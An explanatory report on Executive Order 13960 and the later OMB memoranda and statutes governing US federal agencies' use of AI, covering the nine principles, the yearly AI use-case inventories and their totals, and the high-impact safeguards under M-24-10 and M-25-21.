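# Executive Order 13960 and the rules for federal agencies' use of AI

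## What the order requires, and of whom

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, on 3 December 2020. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can revoke it. The order's main provisions set nine principles for how civilian agencies design, develop, acquire and use artificial intelligence (AI), and required each agency to compile and publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses. The government published the text, the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), in its official journal, the Federal Register (2020), on 8 December.

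No president has revoked the order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding policy memoranda to agencies, still relies on it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites the order, along with a statute and a memorandum, as a basis for requiring agencies to report their AI use.

### Background

Trump had signed an earlier order on AI, Executive Order 13859, in February 2019. That order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2019), launched the American AI Initiative, which covered research spending, access to federal data and computing power, technical standards, worker training and the regulation of AI in industry. For the program's purposes, AI meant "the full extent of Federal investments in AI". That definition suits a research budget but is little help to an agency checking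 whether its own fraud-detection software is sound.

The Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI on 24 February 2020. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence followed on 23 July with its own principles and a framework for applying them. Civilian agencies had no common equivalent, although they were already using AI to combat fraud, model weather patterns and process grant applications. According to *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2020), the White House's short summary of Executive Order 13960, the order's nine principles build on the defense and intelligence ones and extend to other federal uses. The order's stated reason for the principles is that the continued adoption of AI would "depend significantly" on public trust.

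### The nine principles

Section 3 of the order lists the principles. In plain words:

1. Lawful and respectful of the nation's values. Agencies must comply with the Constitution and all other law, including the law on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
2. Purposeful and performance-driven. Agencies must look for uses whose benefits significantly outweigh the risks, and whose risks they can assess and manage.
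3. Accurate, reliable and effective. Agencies must apply a system to the kind of task for which its developers trained it, and it must work well there.
4. Safe, secure and resilient. Agencies must protect their systems against weaknesses, manipulation and attack.
5. Understandable. Experts, users and others must be able to understand, well enough for their purposes, how a system works and what it produces.
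6. Responsible and traceable. Agencies must assign clear human roles, keep each system to its intended purpose and document its design, inputs and outputs.
7. Regularly monitored. Agencies must test their systems against the principles and keep a way to replace or switch off those that fail.
8. Transparent. Agencies must disclose relevant information about their AI to Congress, the public and others with a stake in it.
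9. Accountable. Agencies must put safeguards in place, audit their own compliance with them and train the staff responsible.

An auditor could check some of this by asking for a system's documentation, the names of the people responsible for it, the dates and results of its tests, the procedure for switching it off and the training records of its staff. The order uses "shall", the usual word for a command in federal drafting, for testing, training and assigning roles. It uses the weaker "should" for documentation and the off switch, and it qualifies documentation further with "as appropriate and to the extent practicable".

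The rest of the list states aims. The order contains no maximum error rate, no method for weighing benefits against risks and no standard for when an explanation is good enough.

Two systems show the difference between what can be checked and what an agency must judge. Both appear in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. The Department of Commerce reported using AI to count seabirds and pinnipeds (seals and their relatives) in drone photographs. A biologist can measure its accuracy by counting the animals in a sample of the same photographs, but the department must decide how many miscounts to tolerate. The Department of Homeland Security reported a backpack unit for field agents that analyzes camera and radar data to identify border activity of interest. An auditor could establish whether the department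 tested the unit and trained the agents who carry it. The order leaves the department to judge whether the unit's benefits significantly outweigh its risks to the privacy of people near the border.

The duty to test does not close this gap, because the order requires tests "against these Principles". An agency can prove that it tested its border unit, but the order does not define what counts as a pass.

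### Which agencies and which AI

For its definition of AI the order borrows from a statute, the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019. As GAO sets it out, the statute offers several alternatives, and a system need meet only one of them:

- it performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or learns from experience and improves with data;
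- it solves tasks that require human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
- its designers meant it to think or act like a human;
- its designers meant it to act rationally, as with a software agent or a robot that pursues goals;
- it is a set of techniques, including machine learning, that approximates a cognitive task.

The statutory definition of AI is very broad. Its reference to human-like planning could cover an old scheduling program built from hand-written rules as easily as a neural network, and GAO classes logistics-scheduling software of that type as a first wave of AI. The order uses the statutory wording only as "a reference point" and leaves OMB to provide more precise definitions where agencies need them.

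The order covers both existing and new systems that meet the definition of AI, whether they stand alone or are part of a larger system, and whether the agency or a contractor built them. It applies only if the agency uses the AI specifically to advance its mission, improve its decisions or provide the public with a specified benefit.

The order excludes the Department of Defense, independent regulatory agencies as defined by federal statute, and agencies or parts of agencies whose functions lie wholly within the intelligence community. The order can therefore cover a civilian department but not an intelligence office inside it. GAO treated the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent regulatory agency, as exempt from the inventory, though the commission chose to name a responsible AI official.

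For the agencies that remain, the order sets aside certain uses:

- AI in defense or national security systems, in whole or in part;
- AI inside common commercial products, with word processors and map navigation as the examples;
- AI research and development.

The agency usually decides where each of these lines falls. For national security systems, the order cites a statutory definition "or as determined by the agency", which gives an agency some power to decide what the order covers. The principles "should inform" research aimed at future government use, but the inventory duty begins only once a project stops being research, and the order does not define when that happens. The commercial exemption made sense for spell-checkers and route planners, but it has become harder to justify as more ordinary software includes AI. OMB now requires agencies to report consolidated information on certain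 widely used commercial AI.

### The chain of deadlines

The order required the Federal Chief Information Officers Council (CIO Council) to set a format for the inventories before agencies compiled them. OMB had to publish a roadmap of the policy guidance it intended to write or revise in support of the principles. The order mostly expresses its deadlines as numbers of days. The table converts them into dates, assuming everyone took exactly the time allowed.

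| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name responsible officials | Each agency | 30 days from signing | 2 January 2021 |
| Issue inventory guidance | CIO Council | 60 days from signing | 1 February 2021 |
| Publish policy roadmap | OMB | 180 days from signing | 1 June 2021 |
| Complete first inventory | Each agency | 180 days from the guidance | 31 July 2021 |
| Share inventory with other agencies | Each agency | 60 days from the inventory | 29 September 2021 |
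| Publish inventory | Each agency | 120 days from the inventory | 28 November 2021 |
| Approve plans to fix or retire AI | Each agency | 120 days from the inventory | 28 November 2021 |
| Carry out the plans | Each agency | 180 days from approval | 27 May 2022 |

The last two rows are part of what could be called a consistency review. While preparing its inventory, an agency must check whether the AI it already uses is consistent with the order. It then writes plans to make each inconsistent application comply or to retire it. The agency's own responsible official approves the plans, and the agency tries to carry them out within 180 days.

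On this schedule, a system that fails the review can stay in use for 300 days after the inventory, because the order does not require the agency to suspend it in the meantime. Agencies also do not have to send the plans to OMB or publish them, so a member of the public who reads an inventory may not learn that the agency has found fault with a system listed in it.

Agencies must repeat both the inventory and the review every year. The 300 days end about two months before the next inventory is due.

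Most of the agencies' deadlines depend on an earlier step, so a delay at one step pushes back the steps that depend on it. The CIO Council issued its guidance in October 2021, eight months late. The fix-or-retire plans would have been due on 28 November 2021, but GAO gives the due date as August 2022. An agency could have approved its plans then and finished carrying them out in early 2023, more than two years after Trump signed the order, without missing any of its own deadlines.

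OMB's roadmap had a separate deadline, so its delay of more than two years, according to GAO, did not change the inventory dates. Section 2 of the order places the principles under common policy guidance from OMB, but section 4 sets a deadline only for the roadmap, not for the guidance itself. Even if everyone had kept to the schedule, agencies might have had to judge their systems in 2021 against nine short paragraphs, with no official explanation of what they meant in practice.

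The split between the two bodies did not last. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) replaced the original inventory guidance under the order, and OMB has issued the instructions for later inventories.

### Officials and staff

The order relies on a responsible official inside each agency to coordinate work on the principles, deal with the interagency bodies and approve plans to fix or retire AI. It does not specify the official's rank or profession. GAO counted 29 such officials at 23 agencies in September 2023. Seven were chief technology officers and five were chief data officers, while others ranged from a lead data scientist to a senior counsel. A chief technology officer is well placed to find an agency's AI but may also have promoted a system that is now being considered for retirement. The order does not require a second opinion from outside the agency.

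Two further duties concern the expertise agencies would need to judge their own systems. The General Services Administration, which provides shared services to the rest of government, had 90 days to work with other agencies on an AI track in the Presidential Innovation Fellows program. The program brings experienced technologists and executives into agencies for 12 to 24 months. GAO marked this duty as done, but agency officials said the track began in March 2020, nine months before the order, so little of it can be attributed to the order.

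The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had 45 days to list the federal programs that rotate staff between posts. It then had 180 days to report on how those programs could bring more people with AI expertise into agencies. It had produced neither the list nor the report by September 2023.

### How binding the order is

The order is inconsistent about how strictly agencies must follow its principles. Section 2 sets a policy that agencies shall "be guided by" the principles, while section 3 says that they "shall adhere to" them. The White House used the softer phrase in its summary.

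The duties also weaken as they move from listing AI uses to disclosing them and fixing faulty systems. Each agency "shall prepare" an inventory by a deadline, with no exception for difficulty. It must share and publish that inventory only "to the extent practicable", a phrase that appears four times in the order. The inventory excludes classified and sensitive uses, and the agency may withhold protected information from the rest. Agencies need only "strive to implement" their plans to repair or retire faulty systems, "subject to existing resource levels". An agency that lists a faulty system, writes a plan for it and then runs out of money has arguably met the order's requirements.

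The order provides no funding. Section 10 makes the entire order subject to the availability of appropriations, which Congress controls. Testing, documentation and training take staff time, so an agency would have to pay for them out of its existing budget.

Section 10 also states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If an agency never tests its software and the software wrongly flags someone for fraud, that person cannot sue on the ground that the agency broke the order's testing principle. The person keeps any rights under the Constitution or under privacy and civil rights statutes, since those do not come from the order. Executive Order 13859 ends with the same words, so the clause is not a sign of special reluctance in 2020.

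The order sets no penalty for an agency that ignores it and assigns no outside body to decide whether a system meets the principles. Pressure to comply has to come from the president and OMB, who can direct agencies, or from Congress, its auditors and members of the public who read what the agencies publish.

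## What counts as an AI use case, and what the inventories show

The inventories count AI by use case, meaning one application of AI to a task or problem. In its 2025 instructions, OMB describes a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for a purpose that the order covers. A language model that summarizes medical notes and also answers phone calls could therefore account for two entries, and a tool that thousands of employees use could be a single entry.

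Agencies do not always distinguish the use from the system. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives examples from the Department of Veterans Affairs. One entry, "Summarization of Clinical Data", names a task, while another begins with the name of a security product, Forescout. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats OMB's definition on its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* page, then lists the statute's five types of AI system as things that a use case includes.

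OMB has narrowed the very broad statutory definition of AI. Its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) excluded from the inventories software that follows only human-written rules, such as an old hand-built scheduling program that the statute might cover. It did not allow agencies to leave out a system just because it was simple, so a small statistical model that learns from data must be listed.

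### What agencies must enter

According to GAO, the CIO Council's October 2021 guidance required each inventory entry to include only identifying information, a contact, a summary, the stage of development and whether the agency could release the entry to the public. In 2023 the council issued a longer list, which added a statement on each use's consistency with the order.

For 2024, OMB had agencies fill in 12 basic fields for every AI use, including its purpose, expected benefits and outputs. It added up to 22 more depending on the use's stage of development. Some of these covered obstacles within the agency, such as how long staff had waited for software tools. Agencies also had to answer questions about testing and oversight for uses that affected people's rights or safety.

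The 2025 list has 23 general fields and nine more for deployed uses that the agency classifies as high-impact, the current label for AI with serious effects. OMB dropped the questions about waiting times and computing resources. The list also has no field for consistency with the order, so agencies don't have to say in an entry whether they have checked the system against the nine principles.

Under the 2025 rules, the Commerce Department's inventory entry for its seabird counter would give the problem the department wants to solve, the system's outputs, its stage of development, any vendor and the data behind the model, but it would not have to give the error rate.

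OMB did not publish the 2025 instructions at first, although guidance for earlier years had been available online. The trade publication FedScoop obtained a version dated June 2025 (*The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*). That version set deadlines of 4 November for agencies to submit their inventories and 2 December to publish them. After a 43-day government shutdown, OMB moved the deadlines to 22 December 2025 and 28 January 2026. OMB's data page, *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, later directed readers to a folder of reporting instructions.

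As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventories. Agencies may already have them, since the 2025 version circulated internally for months.

### The yearly totals

Four rounds of inventories have produced five totals, because OMB updated its 2024 file.

| Inventory | Use cases | Agencies with entries | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | 1,241 | 20 | Submissions to OMB by large civilian agencies: 888 public, 353 not |
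| 2023 | About 700 | 21 | OMB's consolidated list |
| 2024, first version | 1,757 | Fewer than 41 | Public entries, with some agencies missing |
| 2024, updated January 2025 | 2,133 | 41 | Public entries |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 | Public entries, including retired uses |

The fiscal 2022 total comes from GAO, which reviewed 23 large civilian agencies. GAO treated an entry as public only if the agency had marked it as releasable. The other 353 include entries where the agency left that question blank, so they are not all secret.

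FedScoop puts the 2023 consolidated list at roughly 700 uses. The earlier total of 1,241 included 277 research entries that GAO said agencies should have left out, as well as nonpublic entries, so the drop is poor evidence that agencies gave up AI.

The first 2024 inventory file omitted the departments of Transportation and Education, as BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* noted at the time. The later table in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* lists 66 uses for Transportation and 54 for Education. The two departments account for 120 of the 376 entries that OMB added, and other additions account for the remaining 256.

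The 2024 file also includes 267 entries from agencies outside the group GAO covered, such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Federal Reserve Board. The order exempts independent regulators, but the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* says the Board publishes its list under a later statute and an OMB memorandum. Within GAO's group of large agencies, public entries rose from 888 for fiscal 2022 to 1,866 for 2024, which is a fairer comparison than 1,241 with 2,133.

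OMB published the 2025 file on 14 April 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Reports differ on how many agencies it covers. Global Government Forum and Government Executive both give 56. Two analyses of the data give 41: *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings, and *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' public register rebuilt from OMB's file.

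The better figure for agencies with entries in the file is 41. Neither outlet that printed the higher number explains it, but it might include agencies that reported to OMB without listing any individual uses, since an agency with no AI must still notify OMB.

### Two growth rates for 2025

Headlines in April 2026 gave two different rates of growth for the same file. Government Executive and Global Government Forum reported an increase of 105%. The other rate, about 69%, appears in Brookings' analysis and, rounded up, in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. All of them used 3,611 as the 2025 total. They differed in the 2024 total they started from:

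- from 1,757, the increase is 1,854, or about 105%;
- from 2,133, the increase is 1,478, or about 69%.

The lower rate is more reliable because the 105% figure treats several hundred uses as new in 2025, even though agencies had already reported them for 2024.

Even 69% overstates the growth in use, mainly because the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) changed which uses it reported. NASA reported 390 uses for fiscal 2022, the most of any agency that GAO reviewed, then 18 for 2024 and 425 for 2025. In the 2025 count, it began to include research and development uses that it had not previously reported. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase did not reflect a major change in the agency's strategy or actual use.

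NASA accounts for 407 of the 1,478 entries added in 2025. Excluding NASA, the government-wide total rose by about 51%. The Department of Energy also grew, from 79 entries to 340, but its totals have changed before when the treatment of research changed. Excluding both agencies, the increase was about 40%. Some of Energy's growth may be real, so 40% is a cautious figure, not an estimate of true growth.

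### Research that may become a tool

NASA's totals swung because research is hard to distinguish from use, and OMB changed how agencies were to separate them. The 2024 guidance excluded research and development unless the AI already influenced decisions about individuals or had an approved agreement for transfer into agency operations. GAO reported that officials at NASA and Energy attributed the drop in their totals to that year's clarification of the research definition.

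In 2025 OMB kept the exclusion for basic and applied research but added another exception to it. Agencies must now list research meant to develop a particular AI application for their own use.

Under the 2024 rule, a NASA team developing software to help a planetary rover choose rock samples could leave the project out of the inventory until the agency approved its transfer into operations. The 2025 rule requires an entry as soon as there is an intention to use the software on a rover. Some of the research entries that GAO treated as mistakes in fiscal 2022 might be required today.

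The change also affects what the inventory appears to show about the government's priorities. Science became the most common category in 2025, and FedScoop attributes this to NASA's entries.

### Chatbots and other commercial products

OMB's 2025 instructions list 20 common uses of AI that agencies may report collectively, including drafting documents, summarizing reports, generating code, sorting email and unlocking a phone with facial recognition. An agency certifies that it uses AI for these purposes and need not describe each instance, unless the use is high-impact. A commercial chatbot can therefore add nothing to an agency's main inventory, even if far more employees use it than use a research prototype.

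EPA, the Federal Reserve Board and the Department of Energy published these lists separately from their main inventories for 2025. The Department of Energy's list includes estimated license counts, according to its *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*.

Other commercial AI appears in the main inventories. Government Executive found 102 entries that used a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 that mentioned Anthropic's Claude. These figures are a poor measure of how widely employees use either product. FedScoop reported that Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three quarters of the large agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. An agency could record a deployment that large as one line in its separate list.

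### Law enforcement and defense

Agencies publish many law enforcement uses of AI. Brookings counted 170 at the Department of Justice and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security for 2025. It is harder to determine how many they withhold.

Under the 2025 instructions, an agency may remove a use from its public list if the law protects the information, but not to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency or a violation of the law. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest.

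AI Analytics found 24 withheld entries in the 2025 file, none from Justice or Homeland Security. The two departments may still have left out some uses, because an agency can remove an entire entry without leaving a trace in the file. In 2024 OMB required agencies to report aggregate figures on uses they could not share. For such uses, the 2025 instructions require only a count of those for which an agency has waived a safeguard.

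An agency may also omit a use because it does not know about it. In June 2021, GAO found that most agencies with law enforcement officers that used facial recognition did not track their employees' use of systems owned by outside bodies, such as state or local governments. GAO recommended that 13 agencies start tracking this use, and 10 had done so by November 2023.

The public inventory does not cover the Department of Defense, which keeps its own count. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses as of February 2026. Adding these to the civilian total gives 3,989. These counts do not measure the military's share of federal AI, since a large program such as Maven, which identifies objects in imagery and video for military commands, could count the same as a small office tool.

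### What the totals show about actual use

Most of the uses in the 2025 file were not in regular operation. AI Analytics counts 1,479 in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed uses and 314 retired ones. Another 338 entries fall under none of these stages. Global Government Forum reports 1,818 uses as deployed or piloted, which is 338 more than AI Analytics counts in those two categories, probably because it includes these entries.

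The number of deployed uses has still grown a great deal. For fiscal 2022, agencies described only 228 uses as in production, according to GAO, although they gave no usable stage for 497 others. OMB currently defines an operational use broadly, as one "actively authorized or utilized" to support the agency's work, so an approved tool that nobody uses could qualify.

The rise of generative AI, which creates text, images or other content, is the best evidence that the kind of AI agencies pursue has really changed. In July 2025 GAO compared the inventories of 11 agencies and asked each agency to confirm which entries involved generative AI. Total entries rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while generative AI entries rose from 32 to 282, nearly half of the net increase. A change in the research definition cannot easily explain that rise, because 61% of the generative AI entries supported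 internal work such as writing and finding information. But 57% of the generative AI entries were still in the two earliest stages, so GAO's figures reflect agencies' plans better than their daily practice.

Adoption is also uneven. Brookings found that agencies with more than 15,000 employees supplied 69% of entries in 2024 and 76% in 2025. Large agencies averaged 211 entries each in 2025, while midsize agencies averaged 48 and those with fewer than 1,000 employees averaged five. Brookings concludes that large agencies are expanding their use of AI more aggressively, and suggests that differences in mission and resources may both contribute. Some of the increase comes from a change in NASA's reporting, and without NASA the large agencies' share would have risen to about 73%.

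Individual uses are difficult to track from year to year. OMB requires a unique identifier for each use but allows agencies to remove that column from their public inventories. Some agencies do not maintain identifiers, and OMB left the identifiers out of its consolidated files for 2023 and 2024. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name and could pair just over 1,000 between 2024 and 2025. If an agency renames a tool, an outside researcher may mistakenly count one retirement and one new use.

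Blank fields also make it hard to compare years. *AI in Action*, a summary of the 2024 inventory on the CIO Council's website, reports that about half of the uses were developed in-house. Brookings found that contractors had a role in around 63% of the 2025 uses for which agencies gave this information. The difference may not reflect a move toward contractors, because most 2025 entries leave out who developed the system.

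The inventories also omit some AI used in the agencies they cover. Brookings notes that they do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort.

OMB's 2025 inventory fields do not record how many people use a system, how often they use it or what it costs. Agencies describe the benefits they expect but do not have to report the results. The Energy Department's estimated license counts are closer to a measure of use, but a license shows only that an employee could open the software.

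## How Congress, OMB and later presidents built on the order

Agencies needed OMB to explain how to apply the order's nine principles. OMB did not issue detailed rules until March 2024, more than three years after Trump signed the order. By then Congress had passed two statutes on federal AI, and President Joe Biden had signed his own order.

### OMB's missed deadlines

Executive Order 13960 (2020) required OMB to publish a roadmap of its planned policy guidance by 1 June 2021, but OMB did not publish one. On 30 October 2023, about 29 months after that deadline, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023). It listed guidance that OMB had to write and set deadlines for it. GAO accepted this as the missing roadmap, which was generous, because the 2020 order required OMB to publish its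 own plans and Executive Order 14110 gave it new instructions from the president.

OMB also missed a deadline set by Congress. The AI in Government Act of 2020 became law on 27 December 2020, 24 days after Trump signed the order. The act, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code, gave OMB 270 days to send agencies a memorandum on buying and using AI. The memorandum had to cover officials' responsibilities, barriers to adoption and best practices for finding and reducing discrimination. According to GAO, a draft for public comment was due on 25 June 2021 and the memorandum was due on 23 September.

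OMB published the draft on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his order. By early December, OMB had received more than 200 written submissions, according to its response, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, about 30 months late.

The delay also held up the agencies, because the Act gives each one 180 days from the memorandum to publish either a plan for following it or a statement that the agency does not use AI and does not expect to. GAO warned in 2023 that agencies would probably develop inconsistent policies in the meantime. For example, two departments could have tested similar fraud-detection software to different standards and both claimed to follow the nine principles.

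### The inventory in statute

Congress drew directly on the order in the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act*, which became law on 23 December 2022. The Act requires OMB to "consider" the order's principles, the recommendations of the National Security Commission on AI and the views of outside experts when writing the memorandum that was then overdue. This is a weak duty that did not make the nine principles binding law, since OMB could consider them and then depart from them.

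Congress was firmer about inventories. The Act requires OMB to have each agency prepare an inventory of its current and planned AI uses and, "to the extent practicable", share it with other agencies and publish it. The order has the same qualification. The Act also encourages OMB to set up an online public directory of use cases, and the consolidated inventory largely serves that purpose.

If a president revoked the 2020 order, the Act's inventory provision would still require agencies to list their AI systems, but not to check them against the order's principles or to fix or retire any that failed.

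The Act's inventory duty is also temporary. OMB had 60 days from 23 December 2022, when the Act became law, to impose the duty and must keep it in place "continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". The 60 days ended on 21 February 2023, so the duty lapses on 21 February 2028. GAO gives the starting date as 23 February 2023, which would move the end to 23 February 2028. The five years could also be counted from the day the Act became law, which would end the duty on 23 December 2027. The February date fits the wording better because "thereafter" follows the 60-day deadline.

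If agencies keep publishing each year's inventory in late January of the following year, the 2027 inventories will appear a few weeks before the statutory duty lapses. The Act will not require the 2028 inventories unless Congress extends it. The order's annual duty has no end date, so it could outlast the statute, but a president could revoke it without asking Congress.

The later rules also reach independent regulators, which the order exempts. The Federal Reserve Board, for example, cites the AI in Government Act and OMB's current memorandum on AI use, M-25-21 (Executive Office of the President, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, 2025), as the authorities for its inventory. The parts of the Act that the Board cites require a compliance plan but do not mention an inventory. In practice, the Board's duty to publish an inventory each year comes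 from the memorandum, and OMB could drop that duty once the 2022 statute no longer obliges it to require inventories.

### Biden's order and the first detailed safeguards

Executive Order 14110 gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. M-24-10 appeared on the last of those days. Biden's order also specified much of what the guidance had to contain:

- a chief AI officer at each agency, who would take on the duties that the 2020 order gave to the responsible official;
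- minimum risk management practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety;
- a list of uses that agencies must presume to have such effects.

It separately told OMB to issue inventory instructions every year under the 2022 Act, and to update or replace the CIO Council's original guidance.

OMB turned these instructions into rules in M-24-10. That memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required chief AI officers at large agencies to be senior executives with significant expertise in AI. It also gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply the minimum practices to rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI "or else stop using the AI until they achieve compliance".

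Software that flags a benefit claim as possible fraud shows how much more specific the rules had become. Under the 2020 order, the agency had to test it against the broad principles. M-24-10 presumed fraud detection in government services to be rights-impacting. The agency therefore had to:

- state the expected benefit, with measurements where possible, and identify who might suffer from errors;
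- test the software in conditions close to those of actual use;
- have someone who had not worked on its development review it;
- check whether it performed significantly worse for some demographic groups;
- tell people when its use led to a decision against them, and offer human review where practicable.

OMB still set no maximum error rate. It told agencies not to use AI if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, which is close to the wording of the order's second principle. But agencies now had to document their reasoning and submit it to a reviewer, so auditors would have a record to examine.

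OMB could extend an agency's deadline by up to a year for a particular use of AI, and the agency's chief AI officer could waive individual practices.

### Trump's second term and M-25-21

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation did not address actions agencies had already taken under that order. M-24-10 therefore had to be changed separately. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which ordered a revision of M-24-10 and of a companion memorandum on buying AI. OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025.

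The 2020 order remained in effect through these changes, and M-25-21 requires agencies to ensure that their use of AI is trustworthy, secure and accountable "in accordance with Executive Order 13960". OMB must also run a council of chief AI officers, whose tasks include advancing the order's principles.

As Brookings notes, the two administrations' memoranda have largely the same structure. M-25-21 keeps the chief AI officers, inventories, minimum practices and waivers. The safeguards changed more, as the table shows.

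| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier AI | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Deadline for the practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Extension from OMB | Up to one year | No provision |
| Human review after deployment | At least once a year | Periodic, where feasible |
| Discrimination | Test for significant disparities between groups in rights-impacting AI | Monitor for possible violations of civil rights law |
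| Notice of an adverse decision involving AI | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not a minimum practice |
| Choice of a human alternative | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Not a minimum practice |
| Human review or appeal for the person affected | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | When appropriate |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and data | Also costs and a signature accepting the risk |

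The loss of individual notice weakens the appeal process. Someone who loses a benefit after software flags a claim may still be able to ask for human review, but M-25-21 does not require the agency to tell them that AI played a part. Without knowing that, they would find it hard to challenge a software error.

The 2020 order calls for clear human roles, and M-25-21 usefully adds that a particular person must sign for the risk of each high-impact use. M-25-21 also applies the minimum practices to independent regulators and to Department of Defense AI outside national security systems, neither of which the 2020 order covers.

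### Comparing the two duties to fix or stop AI

The 2020 order lets AI that fails the consistency review keep running while the agency tries to fix or retire it. M-25-21 is stricter. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for their high-impact AI, and they "must safely discontinue use" of any that does not comply, with no exception for lack of money.

But the newer duty covers fewer systems. A department must review a seabird counter for consistency with the order's nine principles, but it must complete an impact assessment under M-25-21 only if the counter is high-impact. Both duties remain in force. In September 2025, GAO counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements, including the order's annual review and the new deadline.

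M-25-21 also lets a chief AI officer waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary where law and policy allow.

The other exception is for pilots of "limited scale and duration". The chief AI officer must approve the pilot, and the agency must let people choose whether to take part when possible and apply the practices where practicable. OMB set no maximum number of users or months, so an agency has considerable freedom to decide what is still a pilot.

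Chief AI officers have a conflict similar to the one the 2020 order created for responsible officials. M-25-21 makes them responsible for both promoting AI adoption and deciding when a system may operate without a safeguard. It does require someone who did not help develop the system to review each impact assessment, but the reviewer works for the same agency.

### Executive Order 14319 and large language models

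In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which he presented as building on the 2020 order. Agencies must ensure that their contracts for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, comply with "unbiased AI principles", which GAO summarizes as truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

OMB had until 20 November 2025 to issue guidance on applying those principles. The guidance had to let vendors meet a transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt (the standing instructions that shape its answers) or test results. OMB also had to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to reveal a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

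Executive Order 14319 is fairly loosely connected to the 2020 order. Its truthfulness requirement overlaps with the 2020 principle that AI should be accurate and reliable, but none of the nine principles in the 2020 order mentions ideological neutrality. Executive Order 14319 also works mainly through purchasing contracts, while the 2020 order relies on inventories and reviews of AI that agencies already use.

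### What makes a use high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for what it decides or does, and the result is binding or has a legal, material or significant effect. The effect must fall on one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment or other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
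- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources.

An agency therefore has to judge how serious the effect is and how much the decision depends on the AI. To help, OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identification of criminal suspects, immigration risk assessments and screening of job applicants.

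OMB had already used the words "principal basis" in 2024 to define both rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. But M-24-10 presumed a listed use to be risky if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, while M-25-21 applies the presumption only if the AI is already a principal basis for the decision. For example, an agency might use software to score a visa applicant's risk for an officer who also reads the file. The agency would have had difficulty denying under the 2024 wording that the score significantly influenced the outcome, but under the 2025 wording it can argue that the officer's reading of the file was the principal basis.

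OMB also made the presumption easier to set aside. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could do so, and had to report each determination to OMB within 30 days. M-25-21 lets another appropriate official make the determination and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The agency gives OMB the determination on request and must normally publish a summary.

### The high-impact figures for 2025

In the 2025 inventory, 445 uses were labeled high-impact, about 12% of the total. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of them, or about 48%, although FedScoop describes it as having the majority.

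According to FedScoop, roughly 16% of the uses agencies reported in 2024 were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. That is about 340 uses, so the number of risky uses rose by roughly 100 in 2025 even though their share fell to 12%. The share fell partly because NASA reported a larger inventory, in which very few entries were high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been about 14%.

Agencies placed another 110 uses, about one for every four labeled high-impact, in a new class for AI that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency has judged not to be. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analyzed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified these judgments by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

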